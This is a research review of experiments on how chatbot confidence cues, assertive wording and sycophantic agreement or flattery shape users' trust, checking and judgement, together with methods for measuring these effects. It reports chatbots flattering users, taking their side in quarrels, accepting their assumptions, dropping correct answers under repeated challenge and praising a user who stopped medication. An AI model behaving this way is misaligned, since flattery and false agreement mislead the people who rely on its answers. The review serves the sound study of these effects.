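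People rated answers that expressed high confidence as slightly more accurate than those that expressed low confidence, at 3.77 and 3.62 out of 5. The form of the confidence cue made no significant difference. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers also differed by only about 0.15 points, so people were not very good at judging accuracy from the content. The physics problem was simple, and the incorrect answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

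After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of confidence indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. This is expected, because someone who knows whether an answer is correct doesn't need the indicator. It could still have an effect in ordinary use, when nobody reveals the correct answer.

Interviews with eight AI users suggest that confidence cues have inconsistent effects partly because people interpret them differently. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A user who believes this may check less without being careless.

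### Assertive wording and the errors raters notice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), crowdworkers who were asked to mark errors in language models' answers tended to miss factual ones, especially when the answer was assertive. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had the models write in more and less assertive styles, and compared the crowdworkers' judgements with more careful ones of their own.

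This tests checking more directly than a trust rating does, because the crowdworkers had to look for errors. But they may have looked just as hard at the assertive answers and judged them more leniently. The models also wrote new answers in each style instead of changing a phrase in an existing one, so the errors in the assertive answers may have been harder to spot.

If raters overlook errors in assertive answers, training chatbots on their judgements will reward assertiveness even when nobody intends it to. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes answers disproportionately more assertive. *Relying on the Unreliable* also argues that such training penalises expressions of uncertainty. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, which stand in for human raters, also gave higher scores to blunt wrong answers than to hedged ones.

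Models can be emphatic when they are wrong. When Rathi and colleagues prompted models to include an expression of certainty or doubt, about 15% of GPT-4o's emphatic answers were incorrect across the five languages they tested. For two smaller Llama models, the figures were 39% and 49%. Raters' preferences may have caused this, but the models may also have learned emphatic phrasing from the text they first trained on.

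### Rejecting answers and thinking about them

Hedged answers could reduce overreliance without any deliberation, because someone who reads "I'm not sure, but it seems like yes" can just answer "no". People who reject hedged answers automatically should reject right and wrong ones about equally often, while people who check them should mostly reject the wrong ones.

In the medical experiment, general doubt was not very selective by this standard. It reduced agreement by 12 percentage points when the AI was right and 15 when it was wrong. First-person doubt looked more selective, reducing agreement by 3 and 8 points. These estimates are imprecise, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits participants' reports that they searched the web for 34% of the answers with first-person doubt and 23% of those without it, a significant difference. The increase with general doubt was smaller and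 not significant.

The evidence from time spent is less clear. People spent about 23 seconds longer on answers with general doubt than on the others, which was a significant increase. The increase for answers with first-person doubt was only about 11 seconds and was not significant. The extra time may be a sign of thought, or people may just have hesitated over which answer to give. The group without the AI spent less time per question than the groups with it, even though nearly everyone in that group searched the web and their answers were the most accurate.

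Participants may also have overstated how much they checked. In the groups with the AI, they said they had used their own reading of its linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the links' titles. First-person doubt didn't significantly increase clicks, so any additional checking seems to have happened outside those links. Thirteen participants did say, without being asked about it specifically, that the AI's doubt had led them to do their own search.

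The red highlights in the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues more clearly prompted users to check the answer, perhaps because they marked particular numbers, so users knew what to ask about. Users can't tell from an "I'm not sure" at the start of a long answer which part to ask about.

A teaching chatbot that always expresses uncertainty gives even less guidance. *Supporting Learners’ Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested one with people learning science and mathematics. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the learners may explain some of the results.

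Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep learners engaged even when they stop using the chatbot. Students benefit from adopting fewer wrong answers, but they can do that by ignoring the chatbot altogether. To learn from a doubtful answer, they have to work out what is wrong with it or find a better one.

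## Experiments that vary how far the chatbot agrees

A chatbot that sides with a user often also takes a friendly tone and adds a compliment. Any of these could affect how much the user thinks, and people seem to notice them separately. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read a conversation between a chatbot and a user and describe the chatbot. The ratings fell into three related groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. People tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, while their view of uncritical agreement was less clear.

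Researchers have to vary one of these without the others to find out which matters. The experiments that come closest suggest that what a chatbot says in users' favour affects their judgement more than its praise or warmth does. They provide much less evidence about how much users think, because the researchers mostly measured what users concluded.

### Agreement and warmth in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on quarrels, with 2,405 participants in total. One experiment, with 804 participants, varied agreement and warmth separately. Participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members thought the writer was in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o took the writer's side.

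Each participant read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had supposedly done. The reply was also either warm and human-like, with some emotion and informality, or neutral and machine-like. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after an affirming reply than after a disapproving one, in this experiment and the other two.

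| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The warm style didn't significantly change either rating, and it didn't significantly change the effect of agreement. The experiment could have missed a small effect of warmth, since the margin of error for agreement was about 0.3 points either way and the margin for style was presumably similar. But it would almost certainly have detected one anywhere near as large as the effect of agreement.

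In the second experiment, everyone read the machine-like replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants trusted the replies more and thought them better, but the replies influenced their view of the quarrel no more than the same words from an AI did.

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people knew more about their own quarrels and had already formed a view. Cheng and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that they steered participants towards ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so the results may not apply to serious ones. The affirming chatbot did endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. In a separate test, 11 models sided with the writer in 51% of forum posts where members had condemned the writer's behaviour.

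Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that tone had no bearing on the results (Fortune, 2026). This is a fair summary of how people judged the quarrels, but tone slightly affected trust. Affirmation increased people's trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm.

The experiment separates agreement from warmth but not from praise, because telling people they behaved well is itself praise. Affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so readers had less to consider, whether or not they enjoyed being agreed with.

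The experiments also did not include a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the comparison model in the imagined quarrels as critical but polite. Some of the two-point difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, rather than from agreement making them surer.

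### Agreement with and without facts

A chatbot can agree with someone by saying "I think so too" or by listing facts that support their view. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 participants in total. The last experiment compared these two ways of agreeing.

The first experiment showed that agreement had an effect. Hedrih (2026) describes it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot without either instruction, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

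Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain. The questioning chatbot made views 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. A second experiment, with 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and extended the comparison to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

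In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to a validating or a disagreeable chatbot, which either gave facts or only expressed agreement or disagreement. People ended up with more extreme views after talking to the validating chatbot than after talking to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while validation increased their enjoyment.

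This counts against the idea that people become surer because agreement is pleasant and discourages thinking. If that were the main reason, validation without facts should also have made a difference. As Batista and Griffiths argue, one-sided evidence can make people surer even if they consider it carefully.

The experiment compared facts on the user's side with facts on the other side, so it doesn't show which of them changed people's views. The first experiment suggests that both did, by similar amounts. These effects may not have been consistent. Rathje and colleagues state without qualification in their abstract that disagreeable chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, write more cautiously that explicitly agreeable or disagreeable models sometimes shifted attitudes.

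Agreement alone might matter more when people have no settled view. Someone who has supported gun control for years learns little from hearing a chatbot agree. But someone who has just read about a quarrel and doesn't know what to make of it could reasonably treat the chatbot's verdict as evidence. That may be one reason Cheng and colleagues found much larger effects on people's judgements.

### Agreement with compliments

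Compliments can make agreement less convincing. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot running GPT-4o. The chatbot described benefits and drawbacks, then asked for the participant's opinion. It then either adopted that opinion and argued only for that side, or continued to present both sides. Sun and Wang also instructed some versions to be warm and give praise such as "That's an excellent point!", and others to remain neutral and professional.

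Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Style | Continued to present both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreeing with users made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic but made the complimentary one seem less authentic. Sun and Wang infer that trust followed the same pattern, because people who found the chatbot authentic also tended to trust it. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trusted affirmation less when the reply was warm.

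Participants' comments suggest a reason. In the group that received both agreement and compliments, 26 people were sceptical, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Someone whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it agreed because "I was making good points". If this reaction is common, neutral agreement may mislead users more than agreement with compliments, because it gives them less reason to wonder why the chatbot agrees.

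However, the experiment was a weak test of praise, because people rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly higher than the neutral ones for being encouraging, friendly and complimentary (4.97 versus 4.81 out of 7). The neutral chatbots were also more formal, so formality may explain some of the difference in authenticity.

Opinions of self-driving cars didn't change significantly overall. Sun and Wang report that when the chatbot's tone was neutral, 72.9% of people it agreed with had their opinion "reinforced", compared with 57.1% of those it gave both sides. When the chatbot complimented people, the figures were 67.9% and 60.4%. But Sun and Wang counted unchanged opinions as reinforced and report no test of these differences, so the results are only weak evidence that agreement hardened opinions.

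### People with a chatbot and people without one

Most of these experiments compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would have judged better on their own. Ben Tappin raises this objection to Cheng and colleagues' experiments in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* In one experiment, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified. Someone who doesn't discuss a quarrel with a chatbot may well confide in a friend instead, and the friend might take their side more than that chatbot would.

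Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions people made with and without chatbots. About 1,500 people each faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how much tax someone owed, or whether to support a policy that raised both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes, and for others they went straight to their final choice.

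Of the considerations that the ordinary version of the chatbot raised, 62% supported the way the user was leaning. Yet the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions differed by 0.22 standard deviations less when they had talked to the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

One-sided advice can make people more moderate if it is less one-sided than their own thinking. Suppose someone leaning towards a generous gift has thought of three reasons, all in favour, and the chatbot adds five in favour and three against. Most of the chatbot's reasons favour the gift, but the user now knows eight reasons for it and three against, so the share in favour has fallen from 100% to 73%.

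Conlon and Schwardmann suggest another explanation, that people expect chatbots to take their side and discount what they hear accordingly. In support, they found that choices converged less among people who rarely use AI, who presumably know less about what to expect. They also tested a version of the chatbot instructed to help users feel confident in the way they were leaning. Choices converged less with this version, as one would expect if people didn't allow for its extra bias, but were still no further apart than without a chatbot.

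The chatbot also made people more confident that they had chosen well and slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on questions with a correct answer. So higher confidence after talking to an agreeable chatbot isn't always misplaced.

These results and the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues suggest that an ordinary chatbot's agreement doesn't usually make people more extreme than they would be without it. Personal conflicts may be different, because someone who has fallen out with a sister has more at stake than someone who has just read a tax puzzle, and may badly want to hear that it was the sister's fault.

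### The approval that agreeable chatbots earn

People generally prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that criticises them. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and 6% to 9% higher in trust. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the affirming chatbot. Many described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw validating chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users who mistake agreement for impartiality have less reason to seek a second opinion.

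Agreement may feel supportive even without a warmer tone. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone and formatting, and varied only how the chatbots responded to people's views. One version affirmed those views and another presented several perspectives without taking sides. The researchers report that the affirming chatbot immediately gave people emotional support and reassurance about their own worth. If people experience agreement as warmth, asking them how warm a chatbot seemed won't separate the effect of agreement from that of a warm tone.

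The preference for agreement has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The default had no special instructions. A mildly agreeable persona acknowledged the user's perspective before gently raising any concerns, and a strongly agreeable one put agreement before accuracy. The first five rows of the table show results from standard tests of the model, and the last two show results from an experiment in which 200 people each discussed three policies with one persona.

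| | Objective | Default | Mildly agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Validated the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Accepted the user's assumptions | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
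| Discussions after which the person's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions after which the person's confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

The instructions had little effect on the model's knowledge but greatly affected whether it kept its answers. Their effect also varied by type of agreement. For example, the two agreeable personas validated users equally often, but the stronger one was more likely to accept users' assumptions.

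In the experiment, people discussed moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the objective persona and 4.41 with the default. But neither agreeable persona scored significantly better than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People seem to dislike criticism more than they want more agreement, perhaps because ordinary chatbots already agree so much.

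The personas made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions. People were more likely to lose confidence after a discussion with the objective persona than with the default, but this result is uncertain because the overall difference between the four personas narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056) after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Confidence also fell more often with the strongly agreeable persona than with the default, which would be unexpected if agreement protects confidence. On average, confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between personas.

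Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the personas' tone as well as how much they agreed. The low ratings may therefore be a reaction to disagreement itself or to the way the objective persona expressed it.

### Whether people thought less

Almost everything these researchers measured is a possible result of thinking less, not a measure of thinking. Cheng and colleagues also measured behaviour, by having people write a message to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. But an apology, like a rating of conviction, doesn't show how much thought someone gave to the quarrel.

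Sun and Wang came closer to measuring scrutiny. Their questionnaire on reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pressuring them, included the statement "I found myself looking for flaws in the way information was presented". People whose chatbot adopted their opinion scored lower on reactance (2.09) than those whose chatbot presented both sides (2.75). Compliments had no significant effect. This is some evidence that agreement reduces scrutiny and praise doesn't, but the score also included how irritated and angry people felt. Sun and Wang don't report the statement about flaws separately, so people whose chatbot agreed with them may have been less annoyed but just as critical.

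Looking for flaws in an answer isn't always useful deliberation. Someone who searches a balanced answer for reasons to dismiss the half they dislike is thinking hard, but mostly to protect an opinion they already hold.

Conversation length is another imperfect sign of effort. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people sent the chatbot an average of 3.4 messages on each topic, and the number didn't differ significantly between personas. If agreement had made people lose interest in the topic, conversations with the agreeable personas should have been shorter. But people can also keep talking to an agreeable chatbot because they enjoy it.

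Naveed and Fain recorded more of what people did in a second experiment, in which 198 participants wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote each draft without help, asked the chatbot for feedback at least twice, and then revised the draft themselves. The chatbot was instructed not to write or rewrite the emails. People with the objective persona added 14.7 words on average, while those with the other personas averaged 6.7 to 8.9. Only the difference from the mildly agreeable persona was statistically significant.

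The extra words may be a sign of extra effort, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by a language model that wasn't told which persona had given the feedback. The emails were easy to write, so there may have been little room for improvement. The objective persona may also have pointed out more omissions, and people could have added words just by following its suggestions.

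Naveed and Fain cite *Invisible Saboteurs*, in which a highly sycophantic chatbot made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. This resembles overreliance more than a change in political opinion does, because the novices' beliefs were wrong. But novices who check a misconception can still keep it if the chatbot's answers support it.

Researchers could test this more directly by varying agreement without changing the text. If people with credit card debt all read the same advice to pay it off with their savings, the advice will agree with what some of them wanted to do and disagree with what others wanted. Researchers could then record who looks up the interest rates. People who want different answers may also differ in how much they usually check, so it would be better to randomly assign which answer people hope for. Ditto and Lopez did this by telling some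 students that an unchanged test strip was good news and others that it was bad news.

### Whether support can help people think

Supportive chatbots might also encourage deliberation. People who feel attacked may defend themselves instead of considering the argument, and Sun and Wang's participants showed more reactance to a chatbot that kept presenting both sides. People can also dismiss what a chatbot tells them if they think it is biased, and Rathje and colleagues' participants saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased. Users might consider the other side more fairly if the chatbot first acknowledged their own view.

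Thirteen of Sun and Wang's participants appreciated a chatbot that acknowledged their view while challenging them to consider others. One wrote that it validated her side but "offered different viewpoints to get my mind thinking". Her chatbot combined compliments with a balanced answer, so praise doesn't have to come with agreement. But these comments come from people who liked the chatbot, and they don't show that she would have thought less about the same points without the compliments.

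The experiments give little evidence that kindness makes criticism more effective. Cheng and colleagues' participants were no more likely to accept that they were in the wrong when a disapproving reply was warm. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery or validation made critical information easier to accept. In the email experiment, the mildly agreeable persona acknowledged the writer's perspective before raising concerns, and people who used it added the fewest words.

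Warm or gentle criticism could still have a benefit over a longer period. In all of these experiments on it, participants had agreed in advance to take part and had a reason to stay until the end. Chatbot users can leave whenever they like, and a critical chatbot can't make them think if they stop using it. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less inclined to return to an adviser that disapproved of them.

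## What users report about an answer and about their own thinking

Researchers can count the hedges in an answer, but they have to ask users about perceived features, such as how sure the answer seemed. Many also use self-reports to measure deliberation. Users can report their impressions fairly directly, but they find it harder to report how much they thought, partly because they don't notice which questions they failed to consider.

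### Questions about an answer

The quickest method is to ask users a single question. Poelitz and colleagues asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how confident the AI sounded. But one person may take "confident" to mean sure of the facts, and another may take it to mean assertive. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces the effect of such differences. To measure how certain an answer seemed, researchers might ask whether the chatbot seemed sure, left room for doubt and treated the matter as settled. To measure ease, they might ask whether the answer was easy to follow and whether the reader had to reread any of it.

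Rehani and colleagues developed a scale of this kind for sycophancy. They wrote 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, had people use them to rate chatbot conversations, and kept eight. They also borrowed measures from research on other technologies.

| Impression | Sample statement, in paraphrase | Number of statements | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | It questioned the user's assumptions (reverse-scored) | 3 | Developed for chatbots |
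| Obsequiousness | It seemed keen to please the user | 3 | Developed for chatbots |
| Excitement | It was enthusiastic about the conversation | 2 | Developed for chatbots |
| Trust | I can trust it | 3 | Borrowed from a scale for automated systems |
| Ease of interaction | It would be easy to interact with | 1 | Borrowed from a scale for accepting new technology |

The eight sycophancy statements had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 in one sample and 0.83 in the next. Alpha measures how consistently people respond to a set of statements. If there are *k* statements and their average correlation is *r*, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For eight statements, an alpha of 0.86 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.43. Two statements with the same correlation would have an alpha of 0.60. A high alpha can therefore come from using more statements, and it doesn't show that the statements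 all measure the same thing.

A scale also has to measure what its name suggests. Rehani and colleagues checked this with two chatbots, one instructed to agree and flatter and the other to challenge the user. Readers gave the first an average sycophancy score of 4.09 out of 5 and the second 2.70. The borrowed question about ease is less suitable for studying fluency, because a chatbot can be easy to talk to but give answers that are hard to follow.

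Questions that ask users how certain an answer sounded need to separate doubt from politeness. "You might want to reconsider" can express uncertainty or gentle disagreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports that, in its tests, a mildly agreeable persona used indirect language in 91% of its replies, compared with 54% for an objective persona. Users who rate the agreeable persona as less certain may just be reacting to its politeness.

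### Why the ratings can mislead

People may not notice agreement or praise that they like. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about eleven pairs of answers, in which one answer contained a manipulative feature and the other didn't. Only 17 recognised the excessively flattering answer as manipulative, while 29 recognised the manipulation in an answer where the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor. In another pair, the chatbot congratulated a user who had stopped taking their medication, and one participant found this "heart-warming".

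More than 17 people may have noticed the flattery, since someone can notice a compliment without thinking it manipulative. But participants had an advantage over ordinary users, because they also saw a neutral answer to the same message. Comparison seems to be one way people detect sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found that some Reddit users compared different chatbots or tested whether one was consistent.

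Some people welcome a chatbot's agreement even when they notice it. Most of Shi and colleagues' participants resisted the manipulation they noticed, but a smaller group accepted or preferred it when it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Noshin and colleagues report that people dealing with trauma or isolation often look for affirmation. A high rating for agreement therefore doesn't show whether the user became suspicious or felt reassured.

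Researchers can check whether users are missing something by having other people rate the same conversations. Rehani and colleagues' participants, for example, read someone else's conversation and rated the flattering chatbot 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement and the challenging one 2.70. Such ratings can confirm that a chatbot agreed uncritically, but not that the user noticed. A researcher who thinks the effect works through perceived agreement still needs the user's own rating.

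Language models can rate conversations more cheaply than people can, but their ratings can differ from people's. In Rehani and colleagues' studies, human readers rated the flattering chatbot about 0.4 points higher for excitement than the challenging one. When three language models rated a larger set of the same kind of conversations, the difference was about two points.

A second problem is that people who like a chatbot may rate it highly on everything. Suppose half of the variation in ratings of ease comes from how much people like the chatbot, and the same is true of ratings of certainty. The two ratings will then have a correlation of 0.5, even if impressions of ease and certainty are otherwise unrelated. In the discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, the objective persona scored lower than the default for respect, satisfaction and trust, which may reflect three separate complaints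 or just a general dislike of the persona.

Researchers can test for this by checking whether a single overall impression explains the ratings on every question as well as several related impressions do. When Rehani and colleagues compared the two statistical models, the one with a single impression fitted significantly worse than the one with three. The three impressions were still correlated, at 0.44 to 0.58.

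In the later sample, people who rated a chatbot as more excited tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.25), while those who rated it as more obsequious tended to trust it less (−0.34). Agreement was almost unrelated to trust (0.02). People seem to distinguish between the three, but part of the pattern could come from how much they like the chatbot. They might describe the same behaviour as enthusiasm if they like it and as excessive flattery if they don't.

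All three of these impressions concern sycophancy, so a study that also asks about ease and certainty would need to repeat the test with those questions. Researchers can also check the questions by deleting the hedges from an answer, which should change ratings of certainty much more than ratings of ease or agreement. If all three ratings change by the same amount, the questions probably aren't measuring separate impressions.

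The timing of the questions can also affect the ratings. If people learn before rating an answer that it was wrong, they may remember it as less clear or less confident than it seemed when they read it. Even without feedback, people who accepted an answer may remember it as clear and confident because that makes accepting it seem sensible.

Researchers can avoid this by asking before people decide, but a question about how sure the chatbot sounded might prompt people to check its answer. To measure that effect, researchers could randomly assign participants to answer the questions before deciding, after deciding or not at all. If those who answered first check more than those who were never asked, the questions prompted the extra checking.

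Finally, participants can work out what a study is about from its questions. Shi and colleagues' advertisement didn't mention manipulation, but the interviewer asked about it after every pair of answers and defined it for anyone who hadn't noticed any. By the second pair, participants knew what to look for. Researchers can avoid this by showing each person only one kind of answer and mixing the important questions with unrelated ones, or by asking the revealing questions last. Zhi and colleagues had people recall the documents before showing them a list of titles, and had them assess their own critical thinking after all the tests. But a survey before the task had already asked how confident they were in their critical thinking, which may have given them a clue.

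### What workers report about critical thinking

In an early large survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) questioned 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 555 of them (59%). One nurse, for example, checked a diabetes leaflet written by ChatGPT against her hospital's guidelines.

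Participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the AI's ability to do each task. In Lee and colleagues' logistic regression, each additional point of confidence roughly halved the odds that they reported critical thinking (coefficient −0.69, and *e*<sup>−0.69</sup> ≈ 0.5). If a worker had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking (odds of 1.5), one more point of confidence in the AI would reduce it to 43% (odds of 0.75).

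Users' confidence in themselves had the opposite association. Each additional point of confidence in doing the task without AI was associated with about 30% higher odds of reported critical thinking, and each point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output with about 36% higher odds. General trust in generative AI had no significant association with critical thinking once the analysis included these ratings. Asking users about AI in general may therefore miss differences that asking about a particular task can reveal.

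The survey doesn't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. A simple task, such as asking ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional, may both make people confident in the AI and require little critical thinking. Lee and colleagues' analysis accounted for the type of task but not its difficulty or importance. When participants explained why they hadn't thought critically, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on AI, 55 said the task was trivial and 44 said they lacked time.

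The survey also didn't ask how fluent, certain or agreeable the AI's answers were. Participants may have been confident because of how the answers sounded, but some cited good experiences with similar tasks. Before the survey, Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking, such as checking whether code was accurate. This probably helped them recognise critical thinking in their own work, but it may also have encouraged them to report it.

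Participants then compared how much effort six mental activities took with and without AI. They reported that comprehension, such as organising and summarising information, took less effort with AI in 79% of the tasks where it was relevant, and more effort in 5%. For evaluation, such as checking quality, the figures were 55% and 16%. Lee and colleagues conclude that effort shifts from gathering information and doing the task to checking and overseeing the AI's work.

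Everyone in the survey used AI at least weekly, and the analysis didn't compare heavier users with lighter ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) is therefore inaccurate when it states that the survey linked frequent use of AI to a decrease in mental effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the survey's findings about confidence more accurately. It tests features meant to make people think before they accept an AI's output, and one of its outcomes, as in the survey, is how much critical thinking people believe they did.

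### Why reported effort can differ from performance

Lee and colleagues suggest four possible meanings for a report of less effort. People may be thinking as much as before but finding it easier, leaving some of the thinking to the AI, or thinking less overall. They may also mean that the whole task took less mental effort, not that they thought less critically. These possibilities affect performance differently. For example, if a chatbot sets out the interest rates on a credit card and a savings account side by side, the user may compare them more accurately with less effort.

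More effort doesn't guarantee a better result either. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study repeatedly asked a chatbot for a different way to fix some code, but it kept recommending the same wrong solution. That user could truthfully report working hard despite making no progress.

People may also be poor judges of their own thinking. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, although their essay scores did. This may be partly because of the questionnaire, which the researchers adapted from a scale with questions such as whether people check how well the reasons given for a claim support it. If participants took such questions to be about their general habits, they would have had little reason to answer differently after half an hour with a chatbot.

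The work people produce is also an imperfect guide to their thinking. Lee and colleagues note that someone who uses an AI's answer without editing it may have considered it carefully and decided it needed no changes. A study that records only the finished text would miss that thinking, but the user could report it.

### What people say they ask chatbots for

*LLMs as Oracles* compares what people say about their chatbot use with their actual messages. In the study, 52 people ranked the ways they used chatbots for personal questions, and a tool built on a language model then classified their chat histories. The tool separated requests for a judgement or decision, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from requests for help in reaching one, such as asking for a list of factors that might affect whether the criticism was fair.

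Only 12 people correctly identified which of eight kinds of request they made most often. Random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. People especially underestimated how often they asked the chatbot to judge, decide or write something for them. When one of these uses was among someone's three most common, they placed it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for requests for help in working things out themselves.

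Some of these differences may have arisen because participants understood the categories differently from how the tool applied them. Afterwards, 51 of the 52 accepted the tool's analysis as accurate, but this is weak confirmation because they saw only examples from their own messages and had no independent count to compare with the tool's. They may have accepted its figures for the same reasons that people accept other AI answers.

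The analysis surprised 35 participants, and 19 said they intended to ask chatbots for fewer judgements and decisions. When the researchers asked how a chatbot should respond to personal questions, 22 leaned towards getting help reaching their own conclusion, 6 towards being told what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance. The analysis had just shown them how often they asked to be told what to do, so some may have chosen the answer that seemed more responsible.

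People who ask a chatbot for a decision aren't necessarily thinking less. Someone might weigh up leaving a job for weeks before asking, and then disagree with the answer. But one participant described handing over decisions when under stress: "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me." If someone decides to follow the chatbot's recommendation before reading it, the wording can't be why they stopped deliberating.

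## Measuring the three features in the text

Software can score the wording of thousands of answers, and how much users like a chatbot overall can't affect the scores. But the software relies on words and patterns that usually go with a feature, and these sometimes appear when the feature is absent.

### Ease of reading

Flesch reading ease, the best-known readability formula, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

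206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and plain English usually scores 60 or more. The sentence "Clear the card because it charges more than your savings earn" has 11 words and 14 syllables, so it scores 206.8 − 11.2 − 107.7, or about 88. Splitting it into "Clear the card. It charges more than your savings earn" gives two sentences with 10 words and 12 syllables in total, and raises the score to 100. This is a large increase, but readers now have to work out that the second sentence is the reason for the first.

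The formula also gives very different scores to the hedged and approving answers about using savings to clear a credit card debt.

| | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Flesch reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer | 40 | 3 | 63 | 60 |
| Approving answer | 42 | 4 | 52 | 91 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from shorter words. Small decisions about counting also matter in texts this short. The hedged answer's score rises to 64 if the software counts two syllables instead of three in "interest", which appears twice, and falls to 53 if "Probably" isn't counted as its own sentence. Word order doesn't affect the score, so reversing the words in each sentence would leave both answers' scores unchanged.

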